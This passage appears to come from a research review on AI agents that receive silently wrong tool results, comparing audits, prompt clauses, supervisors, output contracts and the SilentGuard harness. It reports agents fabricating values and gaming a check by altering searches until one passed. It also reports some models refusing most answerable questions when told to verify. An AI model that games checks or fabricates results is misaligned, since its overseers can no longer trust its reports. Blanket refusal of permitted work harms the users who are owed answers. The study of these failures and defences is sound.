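Nine judges provide about as much evidence as two independent ones when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is about 0.44. Assuming that each judge misses 10 percent of faults, Ghanem and Al-Bander convert this correlation into a beta, the share of misses due to a common cause, of about 0.46. That is roughly ten times the top of the engineering range. However, the judges were scoring text, and their errors may overlap less when they look for faulty tool results.

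The conversion also assumes that some faults are impossible for any judge to catch. The same correlation could arise if faults vary in difficulty but all can be caught. Nine judges would all miss 4.64 percent of faults under the first assumption and only 0.94 percent under the second. Data on pairs of judges are consistent with both assumptions, so researchers would have to record how often three or more judges fail together to distinguish them.

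A tool fault, such as a wrong price of $48 in the price table, needs a different second check from a model fault, such as misreading the returns policy.

| Second check on the refund | Wrong price in the table | Policy misread |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same look-up | Gets $48 again | Likely to misread it too |
| Different model, same look-up | Gets $48 again | More likely to catch it |
| Same model, card payment record | Can see $84 | Likely to misread it too |
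| Different model, card payment record | Can see $84 | More likely to catch it |

The second agent may not act on the $84 even if it sees it. In tests by He, Dong and colleagues, some agents repeated a false success message even after seeing evidence against it. But an agent that has only the $48 has no conflicting figure to act on.

### Grading how independent a check is

Ghanem and Al-Bander turn this reasoning into a procedure for auditing AI agents. It gives an audit three grades from 0 to 3, based on who controls the auditor, how much the auditor shares with the agent, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by a regulator's appointee would therefore still get 0 if the auditor ran the same model on the same tools as the agent.

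For the second grade, they assign a beta to each level and calculate how many of the agent's missed faults a second reviewer would catch. They assume the agent and the reviewer each miss 10 percent of faults overall.

| What the reviewer shares with the agent | Assumed beta | Missed faults caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model family, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 9.9 |
| Tools, guardrails or hosting, but a different model version | 0.70 | 29.0 |
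| At most a cloud provider | 0.46 | 50.9 |
| No AI component and no data source | 0.05 | 85.9 |

The model uses a single beta for everything the reviewer shares, including both tools and AI models, so it can't show how much an auditor would gain by replacing only the tools. The betas are also assumptions, except for the 0.46, which comes from the panel of judges.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often an audit would find and report whichever of four faults it is worst at catching. The rate would be 8.9 percent for an outside firm using the agent's own model family, and 51.6 percent for an internal team with a different model, different tools and tamper-evident records. These figures also depend on assumptions about how often each team reports what it finds. The comparison is still useful because buyers may assume an outside auditor is independent without asking which model or data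 it uses.

### Why beta for a tool is still a guess

The refund calculation depends on how often the tool returns a wrong value and how often the agent lets it through, and nobody has measured these two rates together. Tests of real services show which requests the services mishandle, but not what share of ordinary calls go wrong. If the look-up were wrong 0.2 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, beta would fall from 0.22 to about 0.03. At 10 percent, beta would be about 0.59. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that nobody can yet estimate how much each shared component contributes separately.

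The miss rate depends on the task and the set-up, so a shop can't assume that a rate from one of these studies applies to its own agent. Agents in the e-commerce workflows of Zhang and colleagues missed 66 to 79 percent of wrong values. Miss rates that high would raise the refund agent's beta to between 0.31 and 0.35. In a study by He, Dong and colleagues, removing one cue from the set-up made agents much less likely to reread a reservation.

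The calculation also assumes that agents fix any wrong price they notice, but in the e-commerce workflows, agents that noticed a problem often still had the wrong value at the end. This would make c larger than 0.0082. But a wrong price does no harm to a step that doesn't use it, and an agent that misses the error at first may notice it before sending the email. In either case, all three steps would fail together less often.

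The three steps may not fail independently even when the price is right. If one model carries out all of them, misreading the refund policy could cause errors in the payment, the accounts entry and the email. The calculation treats these errors as separate 3 percent failures, so it underestimates how often all three steps go wrong.

Better estimates would need records that link each failed step to the tool result it used. Bug reports rarely contain this information, and logs of failed runs leave out successful runs. Fault injection can show how many steps a wrong value spoils, but the researcher decides how often the fault occurs. The fault's probability therefore has to be estimated from the tool's ordinary use.

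## Remedies that have been tested

Most tested remedies try to reduce how often an agent fails to catch a bad tool result. They add instructions to the prompt, put code between the tool and the model, or train the model on failures. Adding instructions takes the least effort, and the results of testing it appear to conflict.

### Changing the prompt

Kraishan added a line asking two Claude models to check each result, but detection stayed about the same. Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a short clause that told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent, while the share of correct answers barely changed (45.6 and 44.9 percent). Most of the improvement came from explicit errors. Fabrication fell from 15 to 6 percent when the operating system refused access to a file, and from 13 to 7 percent when a log-in was missing.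 With partial data, it rose from 38 to 40 percent. An agent that mistakes partial data for complete data has no reason to apply the clause.

Zhu and colleagues tested a longer warning on ToolMaze. They told the agent that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and that it should consider whether each result is coherent and usable. If no tool could complete a step, the agent was to stop and report which step failed. The warning helped all nine models, but by very different amounts. The table shows success rates in percent, without and with the warning.

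| Model | No fault | Unsignalled, transient | Unsignalled, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.25 → 68.75 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9.00 → 34.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 → 76.25 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6.00 → 25.25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.00 → 44.50 | 3.25 → 9.50 | 2.25 → 6.00 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.50 → 55.50 | 9.50 → 9.25 | 7.25 → 9.00 |

Even with the warning, Gemini, which gained the most from it, completed only half as many tasks with a persistent unsignalled fault as with no fault. On fault-free tasks, six of the nine models scored 0.75 to 3.5 points lower with the warning than without it, though differences this small could be due to chance.

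Sethi and colleagues got the largest improvement by requiring the model to write a status line before its answer, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The instruction lists what counts as failure, including errors, nulls, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. They compared it with two prompts that told the model to verify the result but didn't ask for a status.

| Prompt | Dishonest answers (%) |
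|---|---|
| Deployment prompt, unchanged | 14.10 |
| Verification instruction added | 6.54 |
| Verification instruction in place of the one to rely on the tool | 4.51 |
| Status line added | 0.87 |

With the status line, 92 of the 688 answers went from dishonest to honest and one went from honest to dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the prompt has to name a failure state that the model can choose instead of answering. That is plausible, but the line also makes the model commit to a status before it writes anything else, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

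The status line worked less well inside the prompts of other agent frameworks. On the half of the domains held back for testing, dishonest answers fell from 28.29 to 6.09 percent with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41 to 3.56 percent with LlamaIndex's and from 12.06 to 5.81 percent with smolagents'. A simple program can also read the status. When the model wrote FAILED, the judge rated the answer honest more than 99 percent of the time. When the model left the line out, it fabricated in 46 to 49 percent of cases, so a developer could treat a missing line as a warning.

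Every tool result in the benchmark is unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would score perfectly. The tests therefore can't show how often this line makes a model reject good data. The faults also mostly look like those the instruction lists, and none is a plausible wrong price such as $48.

### Why the prompts disagree

An experiment by Dip and colleagues helps to explain these results because it separately varied whether the agent had evidence of a fault and whether the prompt allowed it to give no answer.

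In one test, seven open models had to report how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a count, and an injected fault usually made the count wrong, for example by ignoring a condition, replacing "and" with "or", or adding one to the total. Every call returned a success status, and repeating a call gave the same wrong number. In some runs, the harness made extra queries that exposed the fault and then warned the agent. In some runs, the prompt allowed the answer "cannot be determined".

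| Evidence of the fault | Permission to give no answer | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 74.0 |
| No | Yes | 73.3 |
| Yes | No | 70.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 18.2 |

Neither change did much alone, but the two together cut wrong answers by about three-quarters. Agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The agents still gave the number, apparently because they thought the task required one.

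This fits the other prompt studies. The status line gave the agent an acceptable way to fail, and the results in that benchmark gave it evidence of nearly all the faults. The honesty clause worked when an error message provided the evidence, but had no effect when the tool returned half a table that looked complete. The ToolMaze warning also names a way to fail, and many of that benchmark's false results contain a contradiction or lack a field, so a strong model can find the evidence by reading carefully. Kraishan's line asked for a check, but the model often had nothing to check the corrupted values against.

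Permission is still unreliable because models use it differently. With both evidence and permission, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0 to 59 percent across the seven open models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 2.3 percent of runs, Terra in 35.9 percent and Luna in 45.1 percent. Telling the three GPT-5.6 models to run the extra queries themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5 percent on average, but they then answered only 20.4 percent of the fault-free questions correctly, down from 92.1 percent. They seem to have refused most questions whether or not there was a fault.

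### Checking the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues gave their agents a supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents. Once a tool had returned an error, the supervisor reviewed every later step and could send the agent a correction, up to five times per run. When the agent submitted its final answer, the system checked it in up to four stages:

1. Grounding. Code extracts the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool result.
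2. Restating. If the answer contains no value to check, the system asks the agent to state its result again and checks the new version.
3. Recomputing. If the answer is a sum, average or count, code calculates it again from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ.
4. Drift. A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

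Totals are recomputed before an answer is rejected as ungrounded, because a correct total may not appear in any single tool result. After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once.

The code handles most of this because an earlier version, which only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, did badly. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

The grounding stage would reject a price of $79.99 that the refund agent invented after a timeout, because no tool returned that number. It would pass an answer that used a price of $48 returned by the look-up. It could also pass an answer that combined a real figure with an invented one, because it requires only one of the main values to appear in a tool result.

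The supervisor and the checks together reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent and raised correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. Fabrication fell for all four models, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. With the drift stage switched off, fabrication was 13.4 percent and correct answers were 54.7 percent.

The system helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. Without the drift stage, the rate was 40.7 percent, no better than with no supervisor. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the supervisor never intervened, because it acts only after an error. The recomputing stage doesn't help either, because it adds up the same incomplete rows.

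The supervisor's instructions may also have suited this test unusually well, because they list the kinds of fault the researchers injected, such as a locked database or a 503 error, and give the right response to each. A company whose tools failed in other ways might see a smaller gain. The supervisor averaged 6.4 calls to a strong model per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. The recomputing stage sometimes rejected correct answers because it calculated a different total from the one the task required.

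### Comparing results with earlier ones

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, check each tool result as it arrives, before the agent builds on it. Their system studies results from fault-free runs and derives rules that those results always followed, which they call contracts. The main kinds of rule are:

- The result contains the usual fields, with the usual types.
- A value that repeats part of the request, such as an order number, matches the request.
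- A price or quantity is above zero.
- A category, such as a currency or an order status, is one that the tool has returned before.
- Two numeric fields keep a fixed relation, g = αf + β.
- Dates come in the right order.

The system accepts a rule only if it holds in every example and there are enough examples, such as three for the rule that a value is always positive. It builds the rules in under two seconds without calling a model.

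In the refund example, these rules would catch a null price, a price of −84 or the wrong order number, but not a price of $48 on its own. If the result also listed the tax, and the tax had always been 20 percent of the price, a price of $48 with a tax of $16.80 would break a rule.

When a result breaks a rule, the system leaves it in place and attaches a note that describes the problem and lists tools that could supply the same information. The agent can ignore the note.

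Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, all with unsignalled faults. Four models from DeepSeek and Qwen completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9 percent) without the notes and 90 of 320 (28.1 percent) with them. The prompt included ToolMaze's warning in both cases, so the gain was in addition to any effect the warning had. The gain persisted when the DeepSeek models had more room to reason.

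#### What made the notes work

The list of other tools seems to matter most. In a separate test on two DeepSeek models, agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no caution, 30 when every tool result came with a general caution that it might be unreliable, and 43 when the caution came with the list. Describing the exact problem made no clear difference, but the test was too small to detect a modest one.

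Dip and colleagues found something similar with wrong counts. Adding the names of other tools to the harness's warning cut wrong answers from 70.1 to 37.2 percent. A warning seems to work better when it also gives the agent an alternative to using the value, whether calling another tool or saying that it can't answer.

In τ-bench, a simulated shop with customer service tasks, the notes helped when a fault stopped agents from finishing. When the tool returned an impossible order status, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 6 of 50 tasks without notes and 20 with them. When the payments on an order didn't match the price of its items, it completed 35 of 50 with or without notes. In AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, it completed 25 of 32 tasks both with and without them.

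#### What the rules miss

The rules flagged 79.6 percent of the unsignalled faults in ToolMaze's harder tasks, but they are partly suited to that benchmark. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore tested them on faults modelled on a published list of silent failures in a real system. The faults' author hadn't seen the rules, and detection fell to about 46 percent.

The rules still worked well when the damage affected a structured value, catching 16 of 20 faults that shifted values into the wrong fields. They caught only 6 of 20 error pages delivered as ordinary content, 2 of 18 substituted identifiers and none of the 16 cut-off outputs. Like the answer check, they do badly on incomplete data that looks normal.

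In these tests the notes had no effect on how many tasks agents completed, since agents completed about two-thirds of tasks despite the fault. But of the 122 runs without notes in which Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace the corrupted value, 27 carried it into a later tool call or the final answer, and 17 of those 27 still passed. The task scorer checks whether the agent did what the task required, so it can miss a false value that the agent passed on along the way.

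Real tool responses break the rules much less often. Panthi and Abdelfattah derived rules from some of the 53,078 recorded responses in a public collection covering 427 tools, then checked others against those rules. About 0.8 percent broke a rule, and these came from 54 of the tools. One flight service returned the message "invalid ident" inside a response marked as successful, and a cryptocurrency service returned an empty object where it normally sent data.

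The 0.8 percent does not measure how often tools fail. Nearly two-thirds of the flags were for an unexpected extra field, which is often harmless, and nobody checked the flags individually. The collection also contains only responses that the tools reported as successful, and the rules would miss wrong values that look normal.

#### False alarms and cost

The rules flagged only 1.39 percent of sound results, but because a run contains many results, 14 of the 114 fault-free runs received at least one false note. The number of completed tasks was 74 with or without the notes, because five runs succeeded only with them and five succeeded only without them.

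Whether the notes are worth having therefore depends on how often tools fail. If a share π of runs has a fault, the notes raise completion by a points in those runs, and they lower it by b points in the others, the overall gain is

πa − (1 − π)b

The measured values were a = 17.2 and b = 0, which would make the notes worthwhile at any fault rate. At the pessimistic ends of the two confidence intervals, a is 11.25 and b is 5.26, and the notes help only if at least 32 percent of runs have a fault. Few companies would keep using tools that unreliable, so the argument for the notes depends on the true value of b being close to zero.

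The notes added about 7 percent to the cost of running the models and raised completion by 15 points. A second model that reviewed each call before it ran added 498 percent to the cost and raised completion by 3.75 points, a gain that could be due to chance. The reviewer was adapted from another group's method and used different models, so the original might do better.

### Withholding a result that fails a check

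Dip and colleagues built a system called SilentGuard, in which the harness decides what to do with a bad result instead of leaving it to the model. It relies on a property that any correct search service must have. Suppose the shop asks how many March orders it refunded, and the answer is 30. The number of March orders it didn't refund should then be the total for March minus 30. For a search F with k conditions, where C is the last condition and G is the search without it, the rule is

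N(F) + N(G and not C) = N(G)

If a service returns a count of 400 orders for March, its counts of March orders with and without a refund should add up to 400, for example 30 + 370. If the service ignores the refund condition, all three searches return 400, and the last two add up to 800. The harness makes the extra searches itself and repeats the test for each condition.

SilentGuard handles each result in these steps:

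1. If the result passes its checks, the agent receives it unchanged.
2. If it fails, the harness sends the same request again and accepts the new result if that passes.
3. If it fails again on an exact rule like the one above, the harness removes the value and tells the agent that it couldn't verify it. It also rejects a final answer with an unverified count, and after two rejections it answers that the count can't be determined.
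4. If it fails only a rule derived from earlier examples, the agent still receives it, with a warning, because a rule of this kind can itself be wrong.

With SilentGuard, the seven open models' rate of wrong answers on the catalogue questions fell from 74.0 to 1.7 percent, and none of them exceeded 4 percent. For the three GPT-5.6 models, the rate fell from 70.2 to 0.5 percent. The open models answered 84.9 percent of fault-free questions correctly with or without SilentGuard.

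The contracts used by Panthi and Abdelfattah hardly helped on these questions. With them, 72.2 percent of answers were still wrong, because a false count looks the same as a true one. The contracts flagged results in 3.5 percent of runs with a fault and 6.2 percent of runs without one.

Withholding a failed value from the agent matters as well as checking it. When the harness rejected unverified answers but let the agent see the failed count, 8.8 percent of the open models' answers and 33.9 percent of the GPT-5.6 models' answers were wrong. In about half of the open models' wrong answers, the agent kept changing the search until one passed the check, then reported that search's count even though it answered a different question.

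#### What the agent gives up

SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by giving none. With faults present, the open models gave no count in 95.8 percent of runs, and their correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. Dip and colleagues use a simple score to judge whether this is worthwhile, correct − λ × wrong, where λ is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one. SilentGuard does better than no protection when

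λ > (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7) ≈ 0.2

Withholding is worthwhile if a wrong count does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. A wrong count probably does that much harm in the case of a refund that nobody will check.

Another remedy had the harness work out the right count by a different route. On the faults it was designed for, this gave 57.3 percent correct answers and only 3.0 percent wrong ones. A later test introduced six new kinds of fault and ran the harness without a model on 216 searches.

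| Method | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

The repair labelled 49 of its wrong counts as verified, which could be worse than having no check, since a user would trust them more. All 53 of SilentGuard's wrong counts came from faults its check can't detect. It also withheld 43 correct counts.

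#### Real services

Dip and colleagues also tested SilentGuard with nine of the public research services that ignore a misnamed filter. When the open models were given documentation with one filter name changed, SilentGuard cut their wrong answers from 89.8 to 21.3 percent. Their correct answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 percent, so here the agents recovered instead of giving up. Most of the gain came from a much simpler check that rejects any filter name missing from the service's published list. That check alone left 21.0 percent of answers wrong.

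This check turns an unsignalled failure into a signalled one. The agent receives an error with the permitted names and corrects its request. The check works badly when the service expects filters inside the search text, because the harness then has no name to check. The gene database works this way, and 57 percent of answers there were still wrong.

The name check also misses values in the wrong format. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for a wildlife database, all answers were wrong with the name check alone. The full system, which also repeats the search with a different value to see whether the count changes, reduced wrong answers to 20.0 percent. Only 2.9 percent of answers were correct, so agents mostly learned not to trust the count but did not find the right format.

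#### Where exact rules run out

Exact rules suit searches and counts better than look-ups of a single record. Dip and colleagues classified 84 operations in 13 public services and found that all 43 searches and lists allowed an exact check, but only 5 of 16 look-ups by identifier did. The refund agent looks up prices by identifier. Even an exact check can't catch a service that gives consistent answers from wrong data. In one test, the full check caught only 2.8 percent of the false counts from a service built to keep them consistent.

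The counting rule also assumes that every record either meets a condition or doesn't. If some orders have a blank refund field, they may appear in neither group, and the check would fail even though the count was right. The check raised no false alarms on 25 live searches, but that is a small sample.

On ToolMaze, only rules derived from examples were available, so SilentGuard could warn but not withhold. It completed 36.0 percent of tasks with unsignalled faults, against 32.7 percent for Panthi and Abdelfattah's contracts combined with a checklist in the prompt. On fault-free tasks, it scored 4.6 percentage points lower than the contracts alone.

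Sending every call twice and keeping the second result did better than SilentGuard on faults that cleared after one call, completing 60.4 percent of tasks compared with 47.6 percent. It barely helped with lasting faults. It also repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, so it would suit only tools that read data, unless the harness checked before resending an action.

SilentGuard makes no extra model calls, but the extra searches and the agent's retries take time. A run with a fault took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as much text. Asking a second model to judge each result took 47.2 seconds and left 71.2 percent of answers wrong when the agent could ignore the verdict.

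### Training models to recover

Another remedy is to train the model itself. PALADIN (Vuddanti and colleagues, 2025) trains it on recorded runs in which agents recover from failures, and looks up examples of recovery while the agent works. Panthi and Abdelfattah contrast PALADIN with their own method, which needs no training and targets inconsistencies inside returned results. The contrast suggests that PALADIN mainly addresses failures that are already apparent. It would probably not help an agent that receives a wrong but plausible price, such as $48, because the agent has to know that something went wrong before an example of recovery can help.

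Dip and colleagues tested training on unsignalled faults, though only with two small models. They showed each model the harness's check as a warning and trained it on one kind of fault. Before training, Phi-4-mini gave wrong answers in every run with that fault and in 73.3 percent of runs with five other kinds. After training to refuse, those rates fell to 0 and 6.7 percent, and it answered all the fault-free questions correctly. The trained model depended on the harness's check, however, and was wrong every time the service's false counts were consistent enough to pass it.

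Training the same model to repair the count worked much worse. It learned to handle the fault it had seen but gave wrong answers in 45.3 percent of runs with the other faults. The results for Mistral-7B were similar. A model that has learned one repair may apply it to faults where it doesn't work, while a refusal is safe whatever the cause.

### Remedies and faults compared

The table lists the tested remedies. The percentage before each arrow is the result without the remedy, and the percentage after is the result with it. The studies measured different outcomes on different tasks, so a larger drop in one row doesn't mean that remedy works better.

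| Remedy | Signalled failures | Visibly bad or inconsistent results | Plausible wrong or incomplete results | False alarms and lost answers | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line asking for checks, Kraishan | No clear change | Not separated | No clear change | Not reported | One line in the prompt |
| Honesty clause, Kaynar and colleagues | Fabrication after refused access: 15 → 6 | Not reported | Fabrication with partial data: 38 → 40 | Correct answers: 45.6 → 44.9 | A clause in the prompt |
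| Failure warning, Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Success with persistent faults: 30 → 42.5 | Success with persistent faults: 9 → 34 | Not separated from the previous column | Success without faults: 71.25 → 68.75 | A longer prompt |
| Status line, Sethi and colleagues | Already no dishonest answers | Dishonest answers, all faults: 14.10 → 0.87 | Mostly untested | Not measured | A few lines in the prompt |
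| Warning and permission to give no answer, Dip and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Wrong counts: 74.0 → 18.2 | Correct without faults: 84.9 → 83.5 | Extra searches |
| Supervisor and answer checks, Kaynar and colleagues | Fabrication, all faults: 17.3 → 10.8 | Included in the previous column | Fabrication with partial data: 38.3 → 32.1 | Rejected some correct answers | 6.4 model calls per run |
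| Contracts with notes, Panthi and Abdelfattah | Not tested | Success on ToolMaze: 10.9 → 28.1 | Caught 0 of 16 cut-off outputs | Flagged 1.39 of sound results | About 7 percent |
| SilentGuard, Dip and colleagues | Errors pass through unchanged | Warns but doesn't withhold | Wrong counts: 74.0 → 1.7, mostly by giving no answer | Correct without faults: 84.9 → 84.9 | Twice the time, nearly three times the text |
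| Every call sent twice, Dip and colleagues | Not tested | Success with one-time faults: 39.9 → 60.4 | Wrong counts: 74.0 → 74.4 | Repeated 2.36 actions per run | A second call each time |
| Training to refuse, Dip and colleagues, Phi-4-mini | Not tested | Not tested | Wrong counts with new faults: 73.3 → 6.7 | Correct without faults: 86.7 → 100 | Training, plus the harness's check |
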